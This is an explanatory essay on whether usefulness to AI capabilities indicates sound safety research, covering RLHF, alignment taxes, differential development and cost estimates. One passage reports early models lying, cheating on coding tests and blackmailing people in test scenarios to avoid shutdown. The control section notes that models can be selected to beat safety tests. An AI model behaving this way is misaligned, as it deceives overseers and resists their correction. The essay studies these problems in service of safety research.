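# Is usefulness to capabilities a sign that safety research is real?

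## What the question means

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A model's capabilities are what it can do, which researchers measure by its performance across many tasks. The same work often advances both. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions also makes it better at the tasks users give it.

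Some researchers take this overlap as a good sign. They argue that a safety method can work only if it reflects how real AI systems behave, and that a method which does so usually improves performance somewhere. On this view, a method that never improves a model probably doesn't reflect how real systems behave. Others reply that advancing capabilities is itself harmful because it brings dangerous systems sooner. They want differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than the dangerous capabilities it must keep up with. *A note about differential technological development* holds that research which advances both usually does more harm than good, even when it advances alignment more.

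How far the two sides disagree depends on what they mean by "useful" and "real". Both words have several senses, and so does "alignment tax", the debate's term for what developers give up to make AI systems safe.

### Four kinds of safety research

Most of the examples in the dispute come from four lines of work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Jan Leike, who ran the alignment team at OpenAI, lists the usual steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Developers collect prompts and example answers, and the model learns to imitate the examples. People then compare the model's own answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the first model trains to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

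Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, as opposed to its outputs. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes what researchers find there as a jumble of tens of thousands of numbers that the model uses to process information and produce text. Some researchers hope to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism, while others want only enough understanding to solve a particular problem, such as detecting when a model is lying.

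Evals test what a model can do or tends to do, and developers, governments and outside testers use them to judge its risks. An eval might check whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it deceives its user when honesty would mean losing a reward. Running an eval doesn't change the model, so Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), classes evals as governance work, which gains time but doesn't try to solve the technical problem.

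Control puts safeguards around a model to prevent serious harm even if the model's aims are bad. A developer might have a weaker but more trusted model read everything the stronger one writes and send suspicious cases to a person. The concern is worst-case behaviour, meaning rare and serious failures, rather than average performance. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a related approach that combines about half a dozen tests and safeguards in the hope that no model can defeat all of them at once. According to the post, a weakness of this approach is that a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes the same tests will gradually select for models that beat the tests.

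### What "useful to capabilities" can mean

A safety method is useful to capabilities, in the plainest sense, if it raises a model's performance. Anyone can check this by running the model with and without the method. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers do so routinely, using stand-ins for general ability such as an agent's score in Atari games or a vision model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. If the score rises as a side effect of safety work, the rise is a capability externality.

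A method can also make a model easier to sell or deploy, whether or not the model can do anything new. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses this commercial sense. It calls an investment in alignment a "tax" if a company expects it to hurt profits over the next 3 to 12 months, and a "windfall" if the company expects it to help them. Performance can improve without sales improving, and the reverse. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safety restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

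Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, relies on the same distinction in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks RLHF does little for the abilities that bear directly on risk and affects them mainly by making AI more useful. One critic replied under the post that commercial success is the problem, because it draws in money that then pays for more capable models. If the critic is right, work that helps sell a model also improves performance, but later and through other people's work.

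The remaining sense, in which the method yields an insight that others use to build better models, is harder to observe. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* divides such gains into small improvements to existing designs and discoveries that open up a new way of building models. In its worrying scenario, an interpretability team publishes a result with some bearing on performance. The rest of the field, which had regarded interpretability as an academic curiosity, notices and starts to mine it for improvements. A before-and-after test of the team's method would have shown no gain. It is also hard to say afterwards how much the publication mattered, because someone else might have found the same improvement another way.

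Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this makes it very difficult to sort research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Ngo points out that links between fields tend to appear only as the work goes on. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on earth. Ngo expects any big advance in understanding neural networks to be useful for many purposes.

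### What "real" can mean

When people ask whether safety research is real, they sometimes mean whether it applies to actual systems. Aschenbrenner complained that many alignment researchers in 2023 were doing theory "pretty disconnected from actual ML [machine learning] models". The connection to actual systems can also come late. Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026) gives the example of situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. The idea made little sense to mainstream ML researchers when alignment researchers first raised it, but it later turned out to describe language models well.

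In a stricter sense, safety research is real if its method does what its authors say it does. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) suggests testing this by using the claimed insight to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. For example, the atomic physicists of 1945 proved their insight by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. The problem need not be about capabilities. Marks proposes using auditing, where a tool is judged by how much it helps a human or AI investigator uncover hidden faults in test models.

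The sense of "real" that matters most to the public is whether the work lowers the risk of serious harm. Research can act on actual systems and do what its authors say without lowering that risk. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined common safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and warned about capabilities research that happens to raise the scores without reducing overall risk. Even people in the field are unsure which work counts as real in this sense. Marks imagines an alignment researcher asked whether a cure for reward hacking (a model gaming its training signal) would be "real" progress if it left sycophancy (flattering the user) untouched. The researcher can't say without knowing how the cure works.

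Much of the dispute arises because people switch between these senses. Someone might defend RLHF by pointing out that every major developer adopted it. Adoption is good evidence that the method works on actual systems, and fair evidence that it does roughly what its inventors said it would. It is much weaker evidence that the method helps prevent serious harm, because a company has reason to adopt anything that customers like. Opponents make a similar mistake when they assume that a method that raised a score also brought dangerous systems closer. A fix that stops a model misreading questions will raise its scores, but may not improve the abilities that make a model dangerous.

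Safety research can be real without improving capabilities. An eval that reveals a dangerous ability doesn't improve any model's performance, but it tests an actual system and may be accurate. The lack of improvement counts against it only if "real" is taken to mean "raises performance."

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, or lost performance, of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its performance form the sum is a subtraction:

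tax = performance of the unaligned system − performance of the aligned system

Suppose an unaligned model solves 80 problems out of 100. If it solves 76 after alignment training, the alignment tax is 4 points. If it solves 84, the training has improved its performance and the tax is −4 points.

Measured taxes are often positive on some tasks and negative on others. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports test scores for two small open models with an alignment adjustment switched off and then turned up. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.22 to 65.50, a tax of 16.72 points, while the score for truthfulness rose from 56.37 to 61.05, a tax of −4.68. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maths tax was only 2.27 points. A method's tax therefore depends on the model and the task. The paper attributes the truthfulness gain to a training signal that rewards honesty,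 among other values, so a reader could fairly describe that gain as alignment working rather than as a new capability.

Some definitions don't allow a negative safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a reasoning model's reasoning performance after safety training, where a reasoning model is one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. If performance holds steady or rises, the tax is zero. A positive tax can be reduced. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the loss to training examples that another model or a human wrote in a style unlike that of the model being trained. Rewriting the examples to match the model's own style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one safety dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the originals.

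Leike prefers to express the loss in computing power, since that converts into money. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's single answer, it needs twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. Leike also counts the cost of doing the alignment work. He guesses that for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, this was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Delay is part of the tax too. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later came down to about three. A method can therefore improve a model's performance and still require a lot of staff and time.

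The answer also depends on which unaligned system serves as the comparison. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) offers RLHF as an early example of a safety method that improves performance, but a commenter objected that the comparison was wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose a raw model scores 50 on helpfulness, 80 after RLHF for helpfulness alone, and 77 after RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The alignment tax is then −27 points relative to the raw model, but +3 relative to the model trained only to be helpful. The commenter preferred the second comparison because it isolates the effect of the harmlessness training. That seems correct for a company choosing between two finished products, but the raw model is the more natural baseline for someone asking whether the invention of RLHF helped or hindered capabilities.

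Another commenter on the same post noticed that people use "alignment tax" for three quite different quantities. All three concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of an industrial revolution, or the work that leads up to it:

- The nearest-system gap is how much harder it is to build the closest safe transformative AI than the closest dangerous one.
- The likely-system gap looks only at the systems people are likely to build. It is how much harder the safe ones among them are, on average, than the whole group.
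- The usefulness cost is how far effort spent on alignment lowers the general capability or usefulness of AI.

The usefulness cost can be negative while both gaps stay positive. Suppose the closest dangerous system is 100 months of work away and the closest safe one is 130, a gap of 30. Suppose also that the likely systems need 110 months on average and the safe ones among them need 150, a gap of 40. Alignment researchers then find a technique that makes today's products 5% more useful and takes 10 months off every project. The usefulness cost is −5%, but the gaps are still 30 and 40 months, because the closest systems are now 90 and 120 months away and the averages are 100 and 140. A developer in a hurry still reaches the dangerous system first, and does so 10 months sooner.

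The post's writers agreed in reply that a negative usefulness cost does not by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They were hoping for techniques that competitive developers would have to adopt because the gains in capability and safety come together. In the example, such a technique would take the 10 months off the safe projects only. If builders of the dangerous system can save the same time without the safety, the gap does not change.

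## The view that useful methods have shown contact with real systems

Four arguments support the view that a capability gain is a good sign in safety research. Trying a method on working models exposes bad ideas. People who understand a system can usually improve it. Companies adopt useful methods without needing to be persuaded. And a field that rules out capability gains may fill up with harmless work of little value. These arguments are independent, and they don't all favour the same research.

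### Feedback from working models

A researcher who tries a method on a working model can find out that the method doesn't work. The training may have no effect, teach the model something nobody intended, or make it worse at everything else. A method that exists only on paper hasn't been tested in this way, so the fact that nobody has refuted it is weaker evidence that it works.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano relies heavily on this point to defend his own work. Since 2015 he had thought training on human ratings was the simplest plausible route to alignment. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always judge consequences and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly to stop. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more boring reasons,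 so they took little interest in the deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to get them interested.

Christiano thinks it is difficult to make progress on the harder problems until someone has implemented the basic solution. Researchers can argue about how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building it and studying it. In his view, a lot of earlier alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF already solves and missed the important ways it fails. Much of that work would be necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback, which nobody could know without trying it.

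Researchers also learn engineering through practice. A prototype from mid-2017, on an older type of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up, and Christiano's schedule for the language-model project was about 2.5 times too optimistic. He connects this kind of experience to a disagreement with Yudkowsky, who often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that people can implement complicated things in small steps, and that some of the plans Yudkowsky dismisses are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. He fears a field that avoids every problem whose solution would make AI more useful. Such a field might do no engineering, and he predicts that it would then struggle to put its ideas into practice.

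In 2023, Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and thought that many of the 300 were doing theory disconnected from real systems. He doubted that mathematical proofs or abstract work on decision theory would solve alignment, since nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition. He wanted researchers to think of methods that might still work on systems smarter than people, and then test them on current models. One of his examples was a prototype for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human supervision.

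An honesty detector doesn't have to make the model better at anything, so Aschenbrenner was asking for tests on real models, a weaker demand than capability gains. He didn't think such tests were enough, either. He expected RLHF, which worked well at the time, to fail once models did things too complicated for people to judge.

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives a more recent example of feedback in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early models with heavy reinforcement learning had lied, cheated on coding tests and, in test scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. To measure such behaviour, Anthropic had one AI agent try to get the model to misbehave and a second AI judge the result. The scores improved a lot between May and November 2025, and simple additions to the training data reduced one type of misbehaviour to essentially zero. Leike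 also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 working on how to supervise models on hard tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and doesn't really know why.

In both cases, the team found out whether its methods were working, as the feedback argument predicts. But it measured misbehaviour, and a method can do well on that measure without changing the model's performance.

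Leike adds that all this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. The feedback argument therefore works best while mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* adds that progress has come in smaller steps than some people feared, so researchers have not had to get alignment right at the first attempt.

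OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, calls for standardised measurement, open-minded experiments and testing. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be moving away from theory, such as mathematical proof that a system is safe. He found this strange because he thought it made sense to use every available tool. His objection seems right, since the feedback argument gives a reason to test theories on models, but not to stop producing theories.

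### Understanding and improvement

Someone who understands why a machine behaves as it does can usually make it work better. James Watt, for example, worked out that the steam engines of his day wasted most of their heat rewarming the cylinder at every stroke, which led him to the separate condenser. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who understands a model should be able to improve it in some way. Marks's test of insight, solving a problem that nobody else can, follows the same logic but doesn't require the problem to be about capabilities.

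Commenters also discussed engines in reply to *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, a 2022 forum post by Kaj Sotala. One compared AI experiments to trying out a new engine and learning only that it ran better or worse than expected. To find out why, an engineer would open the engine up and measure temperature, pressure and friction throughout. Another commenter pointed out that nineteenth-century engineers built good engines without such instruments, and thought those engineers had a general theory instead, which AI still lacked.

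The same discussion includes a warning against inferring understanding from improvement. People can advance capabilities without understanding much of what happens inside their models, and one commenter thought most capabilities work was like this. So even if understanding usually leads to improvement, an improvement may have come from trial and error. A capability gain best supports a claim to understanding when the researcher predicted the gain from the claimed mechanism.

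Sotala defended a related view, that capabilities research helps alignment by showing what advanced AI will look like. His example was InstructGPT, which confidently made up nonsense when it didn't know an answer. A developer who only wants accurate answers has a reason to find out why a model does this and stop it, and so ends up working on a problem close to deception.

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay aimed mainly at capabilities researchers, lists more problems of this sort, including learning from small amounts of human feedback, removing particular knowledge from a trained model, and coping with situations unlike the training data. These are also ordinary machine-learning problems, so a researcher who solves one for safety reasons is likely to improve models too. The essay also advises alignment researchers to follow capabilities work, because new kinds of model can require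 new methods. For example, a model that handles images as well as text needs new tests of whether its answers are factual.

### Adoption by companies that don't care about safety

If a safety method costs money, companies tend to use only as much of it as conscience, customers or the law require. A method that improves the product can spread without this pressure, even to companies whose leaders think the risks are imaginary. RLHF is the usual example. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that the leading developers all use it to some degree, probably because they couldn't compete otherwise.

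Adoption is also an outside check on whether a method works, because a company with no stake in the theory behind it has little reason to keep paying for it if it does nothing. This check misses rare, serious failures that the company and its customers never see.

Companies also compare how much improvement each method gives for the money, as a commenter on the same essay observed. If a million dollars spent on an alignment method raises a model's score by 3 points, and the same money spent on better training data raises it by 5, a company that cares only about performance will buy the data. The essay's writers replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. A company would then have a commercial reason to adopt them, but a capability gain alone doesn't show that a method is the cheapest way to get it.

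The writers work at AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research. In a February 2025 follow-up, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, they compare alignment to solar power, whose price fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. They mention Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city that switched to renewable electricity in 2015 because it was cheaper and its price was more stable. On this analogy, early spending on alignment could lower its cost until developers choose it out of self-interest.

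One weakness in the comparison is that a model bought because it is pleasant and reliable may still be unsafe in the situations that matter, and its buyers can't easily tell. A solar panel bought because it is cheap is still clean, and anyone can check that it burns no fuel.

### What a ban on capability gains selects for

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir argues against judging research by whether it advances safety more than capabilities, because this comparison ignores which advances would have happened anyway. On this account, most capability advances would have, since so many people are working on them, while safety advances are more likely to depend on the people who make them.

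Whether other people would soon have made the same progress can change how a project should be judged. Suppose a project produces 10 units of safety progress and 20 of capability progress, and a reviewer rejects it because the capability progress is larger. If other people would soon have produced 19 of the 20 capability units but only 2 of the 10 safety units, the project's counterfactual effect is 8 units of safety progress and 1 of capability progress, so the reviewer has turned down a good project.

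Pallavi Sudhir worries more about what happens to a field that applies such a rule for years. The surest way to satisfy the rule is to work on something that has no bearing on how intelligence works. Sudhir expects other research to be crowded out by work on AI bias and disinformation, and by safety work on today's systems that teaches nothing about later designs. Work on bias may well help the people it protects, even if it is useless for aligning very powerful AI. A serious solution to alignment would probably require risky steps, such as imagining more powerful designs and finding deeper insights about intelligence.

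One researcher who replied to Pallavi Sudhir described facing this problem. His alignment plans apply to particular designs for advanced AI, so they sound vague and unconvincing unless he describes the designs too. He therefore shares them only in private, where few people can find the mistakes.

This argument is in some tension with the first one. Christiano and Aschenbrenner want more safety work on current models, whereas Pallavi Sudhir suspects that much of that work will not carry over to later ones. All three oppose a rule that excludes research because it might be useful. The selection argument shows how a ban on capability gains could remove good research along with bad, but it doesn't show that a capability gain is a mark of good research, so it supports the view less than it may seem to.

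### AE Studio's case for a negative alignment tax

AE Studio argued in a 2024 essay that researchers should look for methods that make models both safer and more capable, and should prefer them to methods that make models safer without changing their capabilities.

AE Studio thinks nobody can realistically stop the money and competition driving AI forward, so it argues for alignment methods that improve performance. Even a developer with no concern for safety would have a reason to use such a method. People usually regard an alignment tax of zero as the best case, because a developer then loses nothing by choosing the aligned system, but AE Studio points out that the developer doesn't gain anything either. In the best case it can imagine, a method would eliminate the risk of human extinction and also improve models so much that nobody could build competitive advanced AI without it.

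They don't claim to have found such a method. They say that RLHF probably won't work on much more advanced systems, and that it would be unwise to press ahead with capabilities without strong methods of this kind. They also regard safetywashing, which is presenting capability progress as safety progress, as a real problem.

The evidence for this view varies in quality. The best comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A researcher who tested only small models would have concluded that alignment training always reduces capabilities. This also supports the feedback argument, since the improvement appeared only in models near the frontier of the time.

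The evidence from OpenAI's o1 models is weaker. The essay credits their gains in reasoning and safety to training that rewarded each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that o1 was trained this way. A further proposal, to give AI something like empathy or an understanding of other minds, was still a hope when the essay was written.

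The 2025 follow-up adds ten research results, several of which use the word "alignment" loosely. In one, a model generates many answers to a planning problem, then recombines and refines them, and solves far more problems with the same computing power. The follow-up describes this as aligning the model's reasoning process, but a developer with no interest in safety could have built it to solve more problems. Another result averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which preserves more of its original abilities. This reduces the alignment tax but doesn't make it negative. The ten results show that methods which correct a model's mistakes often improve its performance, but they give much less evidence about methods that prevent deliberate harm.

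The plan also depends on a link between a model's abilities and its good behaviour. Leike says in a footnote to *Alignment is not solved* that the simple training methods that improved Claude's behaviour could also make it malicious, and that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version that is just as smart and just as capable of acting on its own. If he is right, current methods do not create the link AE Studio hopes for.

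### What alignment researchers think

AE Studio's interest in the subject grew partly out of a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, described in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Nearly all of them responded to a post on the forum LessWrong. The survey was anonymous, and AE Studio offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first for themselves and then as they thought the alignment community would answer.

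Two statements concerned capabilities:

| Statement | Somewhat or strongly disagreed |
|---|---|
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." | about 70% |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." | about 65% |

Respondents expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities than the survey found. Many apparently believed they held a minority view when most of the sample agreed with them.

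The 2024 essay describes the sample as over a hundred grant-funded researchers. In the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer report that also covers effective altruists, the survey's organisers say that about 80% of the alignment sample, or roughly 100 people, had funding. One critic, who had abandoned the questionnaire because it was too long, suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. The organisers replied that about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. They also report that 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. These figures make the critic's suspicion less likely to be right, but people who volunteer through one forum may still differ from the rest of the field.

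The wording of the statements limits what can be concluded from the results more than the sample does. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so someone can reject the first statement and still think large capability gains are a serious downside. Two respondents told the organisers that the questions were unclear. Neither statement addressed whether a capability gain is a sign of good safety research.

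Other answers suggest that respondents had different reasons for rejecting the ban. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most of them cared about its speed. Berg and colleagues think respondents saw capabilities research moving so fast that alignment work could add little to it. Someone can judge the added harm to be small without believing that useful methods are more likely to be sound. Respondents were also most enthusiastic about evals and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory. They seem to have valued work on real models, but evals and interpretability don't have to make a model perform better.

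Even a perfect survey could show only what researchers believed in early 2024, not whether their methods reduce risk or how much their work speeds up capabilities. In estimating that speedup, they were also judging their own profession.

### Strong and weak versions of the view

The weak version of the view is that a capability gain is an encouraging sign that a safety method is real. The strong version is that a method that produces no gain isn't real. The people discussed here defend the weak version or something weaker.

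Christiano doesn't think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and he wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favours, for example, creating small laboratory examples of dangerous behaviour, which could succeed without improving any model. AE Studio wrote in its 2025 essay that nobody claims every alignment technique has a negative alignment tax. Pallavi Sudhir wants the field to tolerate capability gains but doesn't require them.

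The nearest argument to the strong version of this view comes from a commenter in an online exchange, who argued that alignment and capabilities are too entangled to separate, and that forcing them apart leaves only approaches too narrow to matter if powerful AI arrives soon. The commenter was criticizing research that avoids capabilities on purpose, not claiming that every sound method must produce a capability gain of its own.

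AI companies mostly expect safety methods to preserve a model's usefulness rather than increase it. OpenAI, describing how it trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests, notes that a model which refuses everything is safe, and calls improving safety and helpfulness together a core research challenge. Checking that a model is still useful rules out blanket refusal, but a method can pass that check without improving the model at all. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do alignment research, and reported that the agents' methods improved safety scores while preserving capability.

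## The view that helping capabilities is a cost

Researchers who count a capability gain against a safety project mostly agree that good safety work can improve models, but they worry that such improvements leave less time to learn how to make dangerous AI safe.

### Slowing the danger and speeding up the protection

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development. He doubted that people could hold back a feasible technology for ever, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He therefore argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many groups had offensive weapons.

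Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the idea to individual researchers in *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of his AI safety textbook. He advises them to watch for their work's side effects on capabilities and to speed up safety more than capabilities. He doesn't think the two always conflict. A more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but it may also be better at deceiving people or exploiting flaws in the measure its developers use to judge it.

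The idea amounts to a simple sum:

net value = safety gained − X × acceleration caused

"Safety gained" is how many months a project advances safety research, and "acceleration caused" is how many months sooner it makes dangerous AI arrive. X is the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for dangerous AI arriving one month sooner. Suppose a project gains 2 months of safety and brings dangerous AI forward by 0.1 months. If X is 10, the net value is 2 − 10 × 0.1, or 1 month. If X is 20, the net value is zero, and if X is higher, the project does more harm than good.

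Some people who accept this calculation don't want researchers to rely on it. In one online exchange, a defender of stricter advice agreed that the goal is the best balance of safety over capabilities, but thought researchers should aim for as little capability gain as possible. They argued that the effects are uncertain, that researchers tend to favour their own projects, and that money and competition already push hard towards stronger models. They thought there would still be plenty of safety topics that do little for a model's general accuracy, including honesty, most work on resisting inputs designed to fool a model, and detecting hidden behaviour planted in a model.

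Their opponent replied that unreliability is a major reason companies can't use AI in many of their products, and that a company like Google can't easily deploy a model that confidently says false things. A fix for either problem would be worth a lot of money even if general accuracy stayed the same. The stricter advice therefore works only if researchers can tell which topics are harmless. The two sides disagreed about that because one judged harmlessness by accuracy and the other by sales.

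### Ratios and technology trees

A yes-or-no test of whether a project helps capabilities gives the same answer, yes, for a project that gains 20 months of safety for each month of acceleration and for one that gains 2. If X is 10, a researcher should do the first and drop the second.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that RLHF adds too little safety for the acceleration it causes. It describes RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, in response to people who argued over which it was. It says RLHF helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. It also predicts that people who join OpenAI to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio of safety to acceleration, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to describe favourably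 to their friends. It expects people with many ideas, who can drop a bad one, to do better than people attached to a single big idea.

Comparing how far a project advances safety and capabilities can still mislead if safety has more work left. Suppose safety needs 100 more months of work and dangerous AI needs 50. A project that takes 10 months off the safety work and 5 off the work toward dangerous AI has advanced safety twice as far, but safety still needs twice as long, 90 months against 45.

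*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and charitable foundations to fund the alignment work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it adds to usefulness. The main reason it gives is that companies already pay for usefulness, so public money spent on it may only replace company money. A funder with a large budget would start with the work that has the best ratio and move down the list, so it might also fund some work that improves models a good deal.

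Guest and colleagues also describe a harm they call the dangerous valley. Alignment work can make a system safe enough for its developer to release at a profit while it is still too unsafe for the release to benefit society. Someone who counted only months of progress would miss this harm and record the work as a gain.

Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) argues that the value of a piece of research also depends on what everyone else is building. It compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery makes later ones quicker to unlock. Some branches lead to safe superintelligent AI and others to the unsafe kind. As soon as anyone unlocks either, the hastiest developers start building it. Some players want knowledge, some want profit, some want whichever superintelligence is nearest, and only some insist on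 a safe one.

Suppose a method for making AI agents plan reliably could be used to build both safe and unsafe AI. If hasty developers already have everything else they need for unsafe AI, publishing the method lets them start building it at once. But publishing the same method helps if they are about to build unsafe AI without it and safe AI requires it. Steiner advises groups with little influence to work out where mainstream AI research is heading, and then to look for discoveries in that direction that would favour safe systems.

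Steiner is less worried about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that helps create entirely new abilities. He also doubts that safety researchers can assume their contribution to capabilities is too small to matter. By his rough figures, alignment researchers were outnumbered a thousand to one in AI as a whole. But a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that subfield. Most of those papers had little bearing on superintelligence, and Steiner guessed that the number doing comparable work was about ten.

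### How large is the cost?

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), by staff at the alignment company Conjecture, argues against the excuse that someone else would soon have done the same work. It says that few people work at the frontier, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may go unused for years. It also argues that progress compounds, so a small advance now could bring dangerous AI much closer, and that these advances would add up if every alignment researcher accepted the excuse.

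A commenter objected to the point about compounding. If capabilities grow exponentially, a one-time gain moves the whole curve earlier by a fixed amount of time. For example, if capabilities double every 12 months, a discovery that raises them by 1% brings every later milestone forward by 12 × log₂(1.01) months, or about five days. Ten years later the absolute gain in capability is far larger, but dangerous AI still arrives only five days sooner. Another commenter replied that compounding might matter if growth were faster than exponential. The post's writers said they had drawn their curve only to illustrate the idea, and that nobody understands AI progress well enough to model it properly. On the simple exponential model, the objection seems correct.

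Another reply under the post estimated the cost for safety research as a whole. It has three inputs:

- A is the number of researchers trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter's guess was 10%.
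- C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety by a month. It plays the part of X in the earlier sum, and the commenter's guess was 10.

Take the case where safety researchers make up 10% of the field. In the time they need for a month of safety progress, they could have produced a tenth of a month of capability progress. By accident they produce a tenth of that, or a hundredth of a month, and each month of acceleration counts ten times over:

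A × B × C = 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1

So the harm cancels 10% of the benefit. If safety researchers are only 1% of the field, it cancels 1%.

The commenter thought that even this figure was probably too high and put it nearer 1%, because research is only one of the things that bring powerful AI closer. Others are better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people. If researchers gave up 30% of possible safety topics to avoid helping capabilities, they would crowd into the rest. The commenter guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%.

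By the commenter's account, the main disagreement is about B. Many people in the field seemed to put it near 1, and some near 10 for good alignment work, which would mean that a good alignment idea speeds up capabilities ten times as much as the same effort spent on capabilities. With C still at 10, the share of the benefit that the harm cancels is:

| B | Safety researchers are 1% of the field | Safety researchers are 10% of the field |
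|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Above 100%, safety research as a whole does more harm than good. This happens when B passes 1 if safety researchers are a tenth of the field, and when B passes 10 if they are a hundredth. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that real safety insights are unusually useful to capabilities, because the more useful they are, the higher B is and the more harm they do.

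The conclusion also depends on C, which the commenter expected to rise as the rest of society began preparing for AI, because acceleration would then cut that preparation short as well. With A and B both at 10%, C would have to reach 100 to reverse the conclusion. C may also have been negative once. In the same discussion, Conjecture's side thought that AI progress had turned from good to bad around GPT-2, while an opponent said GPT-3.

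All three inputs are guesses about the average project. A single project's B can be far above average, so the estimate can't be used to justify any particular project. Its author also noticed that many people who call a safety project harmful actually doubt that it improves safety at all. They should say so, since such a project would be a waste of effort even if it didn't speed up capabilities.

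### Soares, MIRI and secrecy

The calculations so far count a month of safety progress the same, no matter who produces it or when. Nate Soares, who was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, questioned this in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagined that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

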